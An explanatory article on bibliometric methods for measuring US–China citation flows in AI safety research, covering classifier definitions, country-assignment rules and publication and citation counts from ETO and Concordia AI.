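# Bibliometric Studies of US–China Citation Flows in AI Safety Research

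## What citation studies can show about two rival countries

Bibliometrics is the study of research through counts of papers, co-authorships, and citations to earlier papers. Universities have long used such counts to judge departments and journals. Governments and think tanks now use them to compare countries, and in artificial intelligence (AI) the usual comparison is between the United States and China.

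AI safety research is a small branch of the AI literature that aims to make AI systems do their intended job without harmful side effects. It ranges from defenses against malicious inputs to methods for keeping a model's behavior in line with human values. Researchers in the US and China publish much of it openly, so a technique from Berkeley can reach a developer in Beijing within days, and vice versa. Knowing whether it does is harder, because a developer who reads a paper and then changes how a model trains leaves no public record. But a researcher who reads the paper and then writes another usually leaves a record in the reference list, so citations are one of the few public traces of safety knowledge crossing between the two countries.

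People care about citations between the two countries because AI risks cross borders too. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is based on the premise that AI systems built in one country can shape outcomes around the world. It compares 44 government and corporate documents from the two countries and finds at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. If developers on both sides worry about similar failures, a fix found by one side is useful to the other. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether safety is a public good in the economists' sense, meaning that one party can use it without leaving less for others and that it is hard to keep anyone from using it. An openly published safety method seems like a good candidate, but how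 much it helps abroad depends on whether anyone there uses it.

Recent accounts also differ on whether US and Chinese AI researchers are moving closer together or further apart. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), a runner-up in an essay contest, Yaqi Li argues that research cooperation on AI governance grew stronger while cooperation between the two governments broke down. Li's evidence is expert dialogues, a shared glossary and some joint statements. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who mapped collaboration across 1.4 million publications in all of AI, label 2022 to 2025 "strategic bifurcation". Both could be right, since Li writes about a small circle of institutions and Zhang and colleagues about the whole field. Neither measured whether safety researchers in one country use the other's papers.

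### From reference lists to a table of countries

A citation is an entry in one paper's reference list that points to an earlier work. *The State of AI Safety in China*, from the Beijing organization Concordia AI (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), describes a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) in which researchers from Microsoft Research Asia and the International Digital Economy Academy tried to improve on Constitutional AI, a method from the American company Anthropic for training a model against written principles. A reference from that preprint to Anthropic's paper would count as one Chinese citation of American work. A reference added out of politeness, or one to a paper the researchers thought was wrong, would count the same, so somebody has to read the papers to tell these cases apart.

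Citation counts also miss some kinds of attention. Zhou, Ng and Tse report that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, put a paper from the Chinese company ByteDance on its list of the best machine learning safety papers of 2023. That is a clear sign of Chinese work reaching American readers, but citation counts don't include it because it isn't in a paper's reference list.

A bibliometric database holds one record for each publication, with its title, abstract, date, authors and their institutions, and usually its references, stored as links to other records. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a corpus of more than 260 million publications that CSET built by merging six such databases. To measure citations between countries, an analyst selects the papers on a subject, assigns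 each one to a country, traces each reference to the paper it cites, and totals the citations by country.

These studies assign a paper to a country by the institutions its authors list, regardless of their nationality. A "Chinese paper" has at least one author at an institution in China, while a Chinese citizen at Stanford produces American papers. Many papers have authors in several countries, and analysts usually handle them with whole counting, which credits a paper in full to every country among its affiliations. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics*, for example, counts a publication with authors from New York University, Oxford and Peking University once as an American–British paper, once as an American–Chinese paper and once as a Chinese–British paper. In a citation table, whole counting adds the references of a joint American–Chinese paper to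 both countries' totals, which makes their citation habits look somewhat more alike than they would if analysts left joint papers out.

The table below uses invented numbers to show the result for a hypothetical field. For simplicity, the field has no joint papers and no third countries.

| | To American papers | To Chinese papers | All references made |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From American papers** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
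| **From Chinese papers** | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| **All citations received** | 1,050 | 450 | 1,500 |

A citation flow is the number or share of references in one country's papers that point to another country's papers. Two countries therefore have two flows between them, one in each direction. Suppose American papers cite Chinese papers 200 times and Chinese papers cite American papers 250 times. The counts are close, but the shares differ widely if the American papers contain 1,000 references in total and the Chinese papers contain 500. In that case, 20% of the American papers' references are to Chinese work, while 50% of the Chinese papers' references are to American work.

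Part of that difference may only reflect how many papers each country has available to cite. Suppose 600 of the field's 1,000 papers are American and 400 are Chinese. Authors who picked references at random would give 60% of their citations to American papers and 40% to Chinese ones. The observed-to-expected ratio corrects for this by dividing a country's share of citations by its share of the available papers. A value of 1 means the country is cited in proportion to its share of papers, and a lower value means it is under-cited. Chinese papers receive 20% of American citations, for a ratio of 20/40, or 0.5. American papers receive 50% of Chinese citations, for a ratio of 50/60, or about 0.83. Each side therefore under-cites the other, and the American side does so more, but the gap is smaller than the plain shares suggest.

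The same calculation for citations within each country gives 80/60, about 1.33, for the American papers and 50/40, or 1.25, for the Chinese ones. Home bias, the tendency to cite papers from one's own country more than their number or quality would predict, would produce this pattern. If American papers were simply better, authors in both countries would over-cite them, but Chinese authors under-cite them in the invented table, so a quality gap alone cannot explain the numbers. A difference in topics could still explain them, because researchers who study how models behave in Chinese will mostly cite others who do the same, many of whom work in China.

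The ratio uses the number of papers as its baseline. A null model usually accounts for more. It is a randomized version of a network that keeps each country's totals, and it gives the number of links expected by chance alone. In practice, a computer reshuffles the references many times. For a table this small, it is enough to multiply a cell's row total by its column total and divide by the grand total to get the expected number. By chance, 1,000 × 450 / 1,500 = 300 American references would go to Chinese papers, compared with 200 in the table, and 500 × 1,050 / 1,500 = 350 Chinese references would go to American papers, compared with 250.

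The shortfall is 100 in both directions because, once the totals are fixed, any one cell of a two-by-two table determines the other three. A null model with only two countries can therefore show that two communities keep apart, but the size of the shortfall cannot show which one is ignoring the other. Adding other countries loosens this constraint. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) compared citations and co-authorship between countries with random versions of the same networks, for all of AI over three decades, and found that the United States and China have long diverged on both.

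The meaning of a percentage also depends on whether it is calculated along the rows or down the columns. Row percentages show whose work a country's papers cite, and column percentages show who cites that country's papers. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) uses column percentages for AI as a whole. Each country's papers received the largest share of their citations from their own country and a sizeable share from the other. US papers received more than half of their citations from abroad, while Chinese papers received half or less. These figures show who uses each country's work, but they do not directly show how far Chinese papers rely on American ones.

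### Who counts AI safety papers

Two organizations supply most of the figures quoted on AI safety research in the two countries. One is the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a free public data platform that CSET launched in 2022. ETO finds safety papers in CSET's merged corpus with a trained classifier, a model that sorts papers automatically. *How we define AI safety* describes ETO's definition of safety research as "broad by design". The *AI safety* page of ETO's Research Almanac gives output and average citations by country for English-language articles. It lists 11,829 articles with an American affiliation and 6,772 with a Chinese one between 2019 and 2024. ETO also identifies top-cited articles, which *Still a drop in the bucket* defines as the most-cited 10% of articles from each publication year.

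Concordia AI is a social enterprise in Beijing, founded by Brian Tse, that advises on AI safety and governance and promotes international cooperation on both. It publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China* and the *State of AI Safety in China* reports, the latest of which came out in July 2026, and runs a platform that tests frontier models for risks. It also keeps a database of what it calls frontier AI safety papers. This category is much narrower than ETO's and covers technical work on the safety of the most advanced general-purpose models, along with some work on AI models for scientific research. Concordia AI takes no money from governments, but it has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, which Zhou, Ng and Tse disclose as a possible conflict of interest. It also has a stake in the growth of the field it describes. These interests are a reason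 to check how it chose the papers before relying on its remarks about their quality, but they don't make its paper counts wrong.

### The missing table, and what can stand in for it

No published study appears to give a US–China citation table for AI safety papers alone, though several datasets come close. ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics* totals the citations each country's papers receive but doesn't break them down by the citing paper's country. *Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics* pairs countries and covers AI safety, but it counts only joint papers per year and drops any pair with fewer than 25 in a year. ETO's *Country Activity Tracker*, a dashboard that runs on those two datasets, adds cross-border patents and investment. Zhou, Ng and Tse count Chinese papers and research groups, and use citation data only as a sign of individual scientists' standing. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and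 Brcic, 2020), an early bibliometric study of the field, sorted the literature by topic, journal and technique.

Totals of citations received cannot fill the gap, because different citation patterns can produce the same totals. Suppose that, in the invented table, American papers had made all 1,000 of their references to American work, and Chinese papers had made 50 to American work and 450 to Chinese. The totals at the bottom would still be 1,050 and 450, even though no American paper cited a Chinese one and only a tenth of the references in Chinese papers were to American work.

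Most of the data for the real table is public. ETO's *Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex* marks whether AI papers in OpenAlex, an open database that also records affiliations and references, are about AI safety. CSET (2026) released an updated version in May. An analyst could join these labels to the references and count the citations. The labels exist only for works with an English title or abstract, so the count would leave out papers published solely in Chinese. Those papers probably cite other Chinese work more than the rest do, so the table would overstate the share of Chinese safety research's citations that go to foreign work.

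Until somebody does this, an answer has to come from four kinds of evidence. The simplest is output, the number of papers each country publishes, and these counts exist for AI safety specifically. They show how much work each country has produced that the other could cite, which is the baseline for any citation ratio, but they don't show who read it. Citation flows address the question most directly, but the measured flows cover all of AI. Safety researchers may behave differently from those in computer vision or robotics, because their field is smaller and younger and the case for sharing its results is stronger.

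Co-authorship figures exist both for AI safety and for AI as a whole. A joint paper is good evidence of contact, arguably better than a citation, because people have to work together for months to produce one. But each joint paper belongs equally to both countries, so co-authorship figures can't show which country relies more on the other.

Artifact use shows which country's researchers depend on the other's work. An open artifact is a model, dataset, benchmark or piece of code that its makers release for others to download and use. A team that fine-tunes another country's open model, or tests its own model on the other country's safety benchmark, depends on that work more than a passing reference would indicate, because without the artifact it would have to find a substitute or drop the experiment. Such use often appears in a paper's methods section, where a count of references can miss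 it.

These four have to be read together to judge whether dependence is one-sided or mutual. It is one-sided if one country's papers rely on the other's work much more than the reverse, and mutual if they rely on each other about equally. The answer can depend on which measure is used. In the invented table, the share of Chinese papers' references that go to American work is two and a half times the share of American papers' references that go to Chinese work. Correcting for the number of citable papers from each country lowers that ratio to about 1.7.

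## Which papers count as AI safety research, and to which country they belong

In the invented field of 600 American and 400 Chinese papers, each paper's topic and country were already settled. In a real study, analysts have to decide which papers are about AI safety and which country each one belongs to before they count anything, and neither question has an official answer. Two careful studies can rank the countries differently just because they started from different sets of papers.

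### ETO's classifier

ETO searches CSET's merged corpus, which now holds over 280 million articles from five sources, according to ETO's *Documentation* of the corpus. An article counts as AI safety research only if it passes two classifiers, one for AI and another for safety. ETO trained the AI classifier on arXiv preprints, which authors and editors tag by subject, and ran it on articles from 2010 onward that have an English title or abstract.

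The safety classifier was harder to train because no authoritative list of safety papers existed. ETO's staff wrote a definition, read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles, and marked each one as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers, using the same definition, independently marked 256 of the articles and agreed with the staff on 75% of them. A model trained on these labels is unlikely to do much better.

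Because 2,806 examples are few for training a model, ETO used weak supervision, which replaces most hand labels with many rough rules. Most of its 83 rules are based on telltale words in the title or abstract, or on where and when the article was published, and 14 are based on whether the article belongs to a cluster of similar articles. ETO applied the rules to a larger set that included 15,000 more AI articles, and trained the final classifier on the resulting rough labels.

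ETO then compared the classifier's output with human labels on a separate set of articles. Of the articles the classifier flagged, 73.1% were safety research (its precision), and it found 79.8% of the safety articles (its recall). At those rates, 1,000 flagged articles include about 731 safety articles and 269 false positives, while another 185 safety articles go unflagged. The true total would be about 916, so the errors nearly cancel out in a worldwide count, but they may not for each country. For example, if Chinese authors tend to describe the same work in different words, rules based on keywords will miss more of it.

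Precision may also be lower in the corpus as a whole. The published scores imply that about 30% of the test articles were safety articles, whereas the Emerging Technology Observatory puts safety at about 2% of AI research. False positives usually make up a larger share of the articles a classifier flags when the target category is rarer. That would be a bigger problem for a citation table than for a count of papers. Wrongly flagged articles probably cite the way ordinary AI papers do, so they would make AI safety citation flows look more like those in AI as a whole.

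ETO defines AI safety research broadly, including work on explainability, unwanted bias, resistance to malicious inputs and alignment with human values, as well as user training where it affects how safely a system behaves. It excludes abstract arguments about what fairness means, most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, and bibliometric studies of the field. It also excludes papers on using AI to detect computer intruders, because the problem they address doesn't come from an AI system.

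### Concordia AI's database

*The State of AI Safety in China* describes a much smaller collection. Concordia AI gathered preprints and papers from April 2023 to May 2024 that studied a frontier model and had a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors". It required a frontier model to get a clearly defined set that it could be confident in, and accepts that this excludes many safety papers about smaller models.

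Translation also affects which papers count as safety research. The usual Chinese term, *rengong zhineng anquan*, covers both AI safety (harm that AI systems could cause) and AI security (protecting the systems from attack). Concordia AI excludes autonomous weapons and most security work, such as protecting a model's data or the buildings that house it. It includes topics that belong to both fields, such as adversarial attacks on frontier models and the misuse of models to develop biological weapons. A search of Chinese publications for *anquan* without these distinctions would find a much larger "AI safety" literature, a good part of it about data protection.

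"Substantial contribution" leaves room for judgment. The papers that Concordia AI highlights include work from Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, from a group led by a professor at the University of Hong Kong, and from an international team with a professor from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Concordia AI uses a more exact rule for its list of key research groups. A group qualifies if one of its researchers is among the last two or three authors, who probably guided the work, on at least three papers.

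The database has no matching set of American papers. It can show how Chinese frontier safety research changes over time, but not what share of the world's safety research is Chinese. It could still be a good starting point for a citation study, because an analyst could count the American work its papers cite.

### A language model reads ten conferences

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. About three quarters of the papers come from four large machine learning conferences: NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI. The study tests whether AI safety research neglects harm to Black people, so it doesn't compare countries. But it describes its method in detail and deliberately defines AI safety narrowly, much as the leading AI companies do in their safety policies.

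A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. Safety meant work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. This first pass found 3,172 candidates. A related DeepSeek model then rated how central safety was to each one from 1 to 3, and Silva dropped those that scored 1, which left 2,182. The model also sorted these into 19 subdomains. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, was the largest at 35%.

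To check the labels, Silva ran the same instructions on samples of papers with a model from another family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper was a candidate for either safety or ethics, and 85% of the time on whether that concern was central enough to keep the paper. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46 for the second decision. Kappa tends to be low when most papers get the same answer, as they did here, and a human reader sided with the original model in 29 of 34 disagreements. Still, models seem better at spotting papers that might be about safety than at deciding which ones mainly are.

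Much safety research appears only as preprints or company reports, including Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, so a study limited to conference papers would miss some of the American work that Chinese researchers are most likely to cite.

### Borderline papers

The table below applies the three definitions to hypothetical papers. The entries are interpretations of the published rules, and the actual classifiers would label some papers incorrectly.

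| Subject of the paper | ETO | Concordia AI | Silva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to break its own rules | In | In | In |
| Altered pictures that fool a small image classifier | In | Out | Out (reliability) |
| Racial bias in a credit-scoring model | In | Out | Out (ethics) |
| Social bias in a large language model | In | Probably in | Usually out (ethics) |
| A filter for a chatbot's harmful answers | In | In | Probably in |
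| A hate-speech detector for a social network | Probably out | Probably out | Out |

All three definitions cover jailbreaks, because these are attacks on the behavior of a large model. The definitions differ on other research into adversarial robustness, meaning a model's resistance to inputs designed to fool it. ETO accepts a paper about a small image classifier, while the other two require a more capable system. Whether a content moderation paper counts depends on whose content the system moderates. A filter on a chatbot's own answers makes an AI system safer, but a filter on what people post addresses a problem that would exist without AI. Deepfake detection is harder to classify because AI makes the fakes. Concordia AI includes it, and ETO's rules could be read to include or exclude it.

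The classification of fairness papers affects the totals most. Silva classified 1,778 papers on fairness and discrimination as ethics. Moving them to safety would raise the safety total from 2,182 to 3,960. Silva also compared the results with a classification of overlapping conferences by Roytburg and Miller, who counted robustness and explainability as safety. The two sets of ethics labels agreed closely, but Silva's safety class was narrower.

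These choices can affect a comparison of countries because American and Chinese authors probably divide their work among the topics differently. *The State of AI Safety in China* found relatively little Chinese work on interpreting frontier models in 2024, and interpretability is the largest part of Silva's safety class. A country table based on Silva's papers might therefore put China lower than one based on a collection with more robustness research. The report found so little partly because Concordia AI's database excludes research on smaller models, which much interpretability work uses.

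### Assigning a paper to a country

A paper's country stays the same when its authors move. According to ETO's *Documentation* of the Research Almanac, if a researcher moves from Texas to Tokyo, their new articles count as Japanese and their earlier ones still count as American. So if a researcher finishes a doctorate at Berkeley, takes a job in Beijing and cites the doctoral work in a new paper, the table records a Chinese citation of American research, even though no idea has passed from one person to another.

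Fractional counting, an alternative to whole counting, gives each paper a total weight of one, divided among its institutions or authors. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) divides papers at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR by institution, so if a paper lists k different institutions, each gets 1/k. Other analysts divide by author, which gives more weight to an institution with several authors on the paper.

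A hypothetical paper with four authors shows how much the rule for assigning papers to countries matters. The first author is a Chinese citizen studying at Stanford, and the second is an American professor there. The third is a Chinese citizen at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, and the fourth is a British citizen at the University of Hong Kong.

| Rule | United States | Mainland China | Hong Kong |
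|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting by location | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole counting, company labs assigned to the parent company's country | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fractional counting by institution | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fractional counting by author | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Fractional counting by nationality | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

In the last row, the remaining quarter goes to Britain. If an analyst treats Hong Kong as part of China, fractional counting by institution gives China two thirds of the paper instead of one third. Depending on the rule, China gets all, some or none of this paper. If Microsoft's Beijing laboratory counts as American and Hong Kong is counted separately, a study of American–Chinese co-authorship would leave the paper out.

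None of these rules is correct for every purpose. Location suits questions about where research happens, and therefore which government's rules apply to it. The parent company's country is arguably better for questions about who controls the results. Nationality would help with questions about migration and training, but papers don't list it. An analyst would have to guess it from names, which is unreliable because a Chinese surname can belong to somebody whose family has lived in California for a century.

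Work from a multinational company's laboratory can be counted for either country. ETO tries to match each institution to an entry in the Research Organization Registry, a public list of research institutions, and uses the country given there. It doesn't link a company's branches to their parent. An author in Beijing who writes "Microsoft Research Asia" can therefore count for China, while a colleague in the same office who writes only "Microsoft" could count for the United States.

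*The State of AI Safety in China* lists ByteDance's Responsible AI team among the key Chinese groups but leaves it off a map of those groups because researchers based in the United States did the relevant safety work. That team wrote the ByteDance paper on the Center for AI Safety's list of the best papers of 2023. Since the paper came from a Chinese-owned company but was apparently written in the United States, it is weaker evidence that work from China reaches American readers.

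How a study classifies Hong Kong affects its results, because universities there publish a lot of AI research. ETO defines "country" as any place with its own code in the international standard ISO 3166-1. Hong Kong has one, but ETO warns that such territories may or may not appear separately in its data. Concordia AI counts the University of Hong Kong group as Chinese. Listing Hong Kong separately lowers China's paper count and makes a Beijing paper's citation of Hong Kong research foreign rather than domestic. China's home bias could then look weaker even if citation habits haven't changed.

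Some papers can't be assigned to a country. Across ETO's whole corpus, which is not limited to AI safety, 21% of articles have no author data and 28% of institutions have no country. ETO includes these articles in its worldwide totals even though they may not count for any country, so each country's share tends to be too low. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* drops unidentified institutions before calculating shares. This avoids the undercount, but the shares are accurate only if the missing papers are split among countries in the same proportions as the rest.

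### The missing Chinese-language papers

ETO's figures leave out some Chinese-language research for two reasons. First, many Chinese journals are missing from its corpus. ETO reports that earlier versions covered them better, but that it and many other organizations outside China have since lost access. Second, the Research Almanac removes any article with neither an English title nor an English abstract, so a Chinese-language article in a covered journal can count if it has either one.

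The omission makes China's output look smaller than it is. It also changes the observed-to-expected ratio, which was 0.5 for American citations of Chinese papers in the invented field. If the field also had 200 papers in Chinese that no American paper cited, Chinese papers would be 600 out of 1,200, or half of the total instead of 40%. They would still receive 20% of American citations, so the ratio would fall to 0.4.

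The English-only ratio of 0.5 is a fairer measure of how American researchers treat the Chinese work they could use, because most of them can't read Chinese, and their not citing a paper in that language is little evidence that they undervalue it. The ratio of 0.4, which also counts papers in Chinese, is more accurate for estimating how much of China's safety knowledge reaches the United States.

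Nobody seems to have measured the size of the language gap for AI safety research. It is probably small for work on frontier models, because Chinese teams want an international audience for that work and the main conferences publish in English. It is probably larger for governance, technical standards and data security, where much of the intended audience is Chinese officials and companies. If so, a study that defines safety broadly would miss more Chinese work because of language than one that defines it narrowly.

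### Adding countries to a list of safety papers

Silva's models use only titles and abstracts, so the classification does not include countries, but another dataset could supply them. *Paper Copilot* (Yang, Wei and Pei, 2025) describes an open archive of papers from dozens of AI conferences, including each paper's authors and their institutions. The project's website also lists countries and citation totals. An analyst could match these records by title to a list of safety papers and get a country for most of them. The results would need checking, because a language model extracts the institutions and, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, makes errors.

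The references would have to come from another source, such as Semantic Scholar, a free database of papers. *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) combined similar sources on a smaller scale. It covered 5,569 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, linked authors to institutions partly through their profiles on the conference's reviewing site, and took citation counts from Semantic Scholar. Even at that size, the dataset needed correction by hand, partly because the same author's name can appear in different forms.

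The other way to build the table is to use the AI safety labels for OpenAlex. ETO's *Documentation* of those labels confirms that they come from the same classifier as the Almanac's figures, so they use the same broad definition and contain the same errors. The conference papers would give a smaller table with a narrower definition. Comparing the two tables would show how much the definition of AI safety affects the rates at which American and Chinese papers cite each other.

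## How much each country publishes and how often it is cited

By ETO's count, the United States produced the most English-language AI safety articles between 2019 and 2024, followed by China. Germany was a distant third with 2,588, and the United Kingdom was fourth with 2,471.

| AI safety articles, 2019–2024 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Share of the world's articles | 21% | 12% |
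| Growth over the period | 66% | 365% |
| Citations per article | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| Top-cited articles | 1,643 | 916 |
| Share of the world's top-cited articles | 30% | 16% |
| Citations per top-cited article | 235.3 | 171.8 |

These six-year totals don't show how close the two countries had come by 2024. If each country's output grew at a steady yearly rate, American output would have risen from about 1,500 articles in 2019 to 2,500 in 2024, and Chinese output from about 460 to 2,100, or from less than a third of American output to about 85% of it. The real yearly counts surely differ, since growth is rarely smooth. But the growth rates alone mean that the ratio of Chinese to American output was 2.8 times as high in 2024 as in 2019.

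The Emerging Technology Observatory found in both of its earlier analyses of the field that Chinese institutions were less prominent, relative to American ones, in safety research than in AI research as a whole. A safety citation ratio that uses China's share of all AI papers as its baseline will therefore set the expected number of Chinese citations too high.

### Similar success rates, different averages

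American and Chinese safety articles are about equally likely to be top-cited, although the average American article has about a third more citations than the average Chinese one. Top-cited articles make up 13.9% of the American total and 13.5% of the Chinese total. Both shares are above the worldwide share, which is 10% by definition.

The two measures disagree partly because "top-cited" is a threshold. An article that barely makes the top 10% counts the same as one with thousands of citations, while an average gives the second article far more weight. Most citations go to a few articles. Multiplying ETO's averages by its article counts gives about 569,000 citations to American safety articles, including 387,000 (68%) to the top-cited ones. For China the figures are 240,000 and 157,000 (65%). Outside the top-cited group, American articles average about 18 citations and Chinese articles about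 14. Roughly three quarters of the gap between the national averages comes from the top-cited articles, mainly because the American ones have more citations each.

The plain average also depends on the age of the articles, because it mixes all six years and older articles have had longer to collect citations. For top-cited status, a 2024 article is compared only with others from 2024. Under the steady growth assumed above, about 55% of the Chinese articles date from 2023 or 2024, compared with 40% of the American ones.

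If every article collected citations at the same constant rate, the American average would still be roughly 15% to 21% higher, depending on whether ETO counted the citations in 2026 or 2025. The actual difference is 35%, so age could account for around half of the American lead. This estimate is rough because real articles don't collect citations at a constant rate, and a few famous ones collect them much faster than the rest. Comparing averages for each publication year would show how much of the lead is due to age.

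Neither the United States nor China has the best record by these measures. Australian institutions average 50.9 citations per article, and 19% of their articles are top-cited. India, whose output grew by 1,481%, averages 13 citations per article, and only 4% of its articles are top-cited. Whole counting credits each joint paper fully to both countries, which brings the American and Chinese rates closer together.

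### Leading universities and companies

Seven of the ten organizations with the most AI safety articles are American, two are Chinese and one, the Technical University of Munich, is German. The table compares eight of them using ETO's counts. The entry labeled Google is almost certainly that company, judging by its size and its place in ETO's earlier rankings.

| Organization | AI safety articles | Top-cited articles | Share top-cited | Citations per top-cited article |
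|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 126 | 20% | 366 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 145 | 25% | 163 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 83 | 17% | 211 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 86 | 19% | 287 |
| Stanford University | 445 | 93 | 21% | 246 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 87 | 21% | 295 |
| Google (probable) | 363 | 119 | 33% | 540 |
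| Microsoft | 326 | 86 | 26% | 305 |

Tsinghua, in Beijing, has more top-cited safety articles (those in the top 10% by citations) than any other organization in the world. A larger share of its articles are top-cited than at any of the four American universities in the table. But its top-cited articles average fewer citations than those of the other seven organizations, and less than half as many as Carnegie Mellon's. China as a whole shows the same pattern less strongly. Tsinghua seems either to have fewer very highly cited articles or to have published its top-cited ones more recently.

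Google's articles make up about 3% of American safety articles but received about 13% of the citations. Without them, the American average would fall from 48.1 to about 43, and the gap with China would shrink by more than a third. The effect of a few widely used methods from one company can therefore be mistaken for a general difference between the two countries' research.

Three of the ten companies with the most safety articles are Chinese: Tencent with 162, Alibaba with 125 and Baidu with 76. Tencent and Alibaba average 74 and 78 citations per article, a little more than Meta's 71 and well above Amazon's 59 and IBM's 45. Only Google and Microsoft have clearly higher averages. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list, which ranks companies by number of articles and so favors large research divisions over smaller companies that publish less.

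### Three releases that do not form a trend

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gave figures for 2017 to 2022, and ETO's two later releases each moved the period forward by a year.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety articles worldwide | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 |
| American share | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Chinese share | 12% | 12% | 12% |
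| American share of top-cited articles | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Chinese share of top-cited articles | 20% | 18% | 16% |

The last worldwide total is an estimate based on the American count and share. From left to right across the table, the American shares of all articles and of top-cited articles both fall by almost half. But consecutive periods overlap by five of their six years, so a real decline would have to be enormous to lower the shares this much.

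The first two releases already make that hard to believe. The second drops 2017 and adds 2023. The worldwide total rose by about 15,000 articles, while the American total rose from about 12,000 to 13,500, a tenth of the net increase. If these changes reflected real publishing, the American share of new safety research would have had to fall sharply in a single year.

The American total fell from about 13,500 in the second release to 11,829 in the third. The third release replaced 2018 with 2024, and by ETO's figures American output was 66% higher in 2024 than in 2019. Replacing a smaller year with a larger one cannot lower the total, so either ETO dropped some American articles from the safety category or its corpus, or it lost the affiliation data that identified them as American.

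Missing affiliations would also explain why no other country or region seems to have gained the share that the United States lost. Between the first two releases, the American share fell by ten points, while China's stayed at 12% and Europe's fell from 19% to 18%. Articles with no recorded country are the likelier explanation for most of those ten points, although the rest of the world could have gained them all. In the current release, the shares of the ten leading countries add up to only 57%, even though joint articles are counted more than once. The remainder must come from smaller producers or from articles that ETO cannot assign to a country.

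The classifier may also have changed between releases. Average citations per safety article fell from 33 in the first release to 28 in the second, while the average for AI as a whole stayed at 16. A classifier that admitted more marginal, little-cited articles could have caused this drop, but so could a surge of new safety articles. The Emerging Technology Observatory reported an especially large increase in 2023, so the drop is weak evidence either way.

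ETO wrote that between its first two releases, American authors had dropped "a couple percentage points" relative to European ones, and that the difference might not be meaningful because its numbers were "fuzzy estimates". But in the published figures, the American lead over Europe shrank from 21 percentage points to 12 for all safety articles, and from 43 to 27 for top-cited ones. ETO may have compared the new figures with older ones it had recalculated on updated data, which would fit the other signs of revision.

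The ratio of American to Chinese articles is more reliable than either country's share, because it stays the same if affiliations are missing equally often for both countries. The ratio has also fallen, from about 3.3 in the first release to 2.5 in the second and 1.7 in the third. Some of this decline must be real, since Chinese output grew much faster even within the current release, where ETO used the same classifier and version of the data throughout. Projecting the current growth rates backward gives ratios of about 2.6 and 2.1 for the two earlier periods. On that estimate, faster Chinese growth explains a little over half of the decline, and revisions to the data explain the rest.

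So the American lead in the number of safety articles is shrinking, but probably at little more than half the speed that the three releases suggest. This conclusion depends on the growth figures, which would be wrong if recent American articles lack affiliations more often than recent Chinese ones.

### Concordia AI's monthly counts

Concordia AI counts only frontier AI safety papers, and its figures show even faster growth. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that Chinese researchers released nearly 15 such papers a month in the six months to May 2024, up from an average of 6 a month over the preceding seven months. That was perhaps a tenth of China's safety output by ETO's definition.

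Concordia AI released the July 2026 edition of the report with an interactive website. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives its main figures as around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026. The April figure doesn't seem unusual, since Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), a podcast episode about a trip to Chinese AI institutions, puts the count in Concordia AI's public database at 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026.

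From early 2024 to April 2026, the monthly count nearly quadrupled, doubling about every 13 or 14 months. Chinese safety research by ETO's definition took over two years to double between 2019 and 2024. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and because the 2024 monthly figure is a six-month average, while the later ones are for single months. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that work on large models grew faster than Chinese safety research in general.

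Part of that growth may come from researchers changing the models they study. The 2024 report counted GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 as frontier models, but not the older GPT-3. A laboratory that switches from testing attacks on a small language model to testing them on a much larger one adds papers to the database without doing more safety research. If Concordia AI kept its 2024 threshold, almost any current general-purpose chatbot would pass it, and this effect would have grown every year. A threshold that rose with the technology would avoid the problem but make old and new counts harder to compare.

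The number of key research groups rose from 11 in the 2024 report to 28 in the 2026 report. This is weaker evidence of growth than the paper counts, because it depends heavily on the rule for including groups. Concordia AI listed 13 groups in October 2023. For the 2024 list, it introduced its three-paper rule, removed five groups for lack of recent papers, merged two at Tsinghua and added four, so the list got shorter while the number of papers more than doubled. If the three-paper rule still applied in 2026, some groups would have qualified only because everyone was publishing more.

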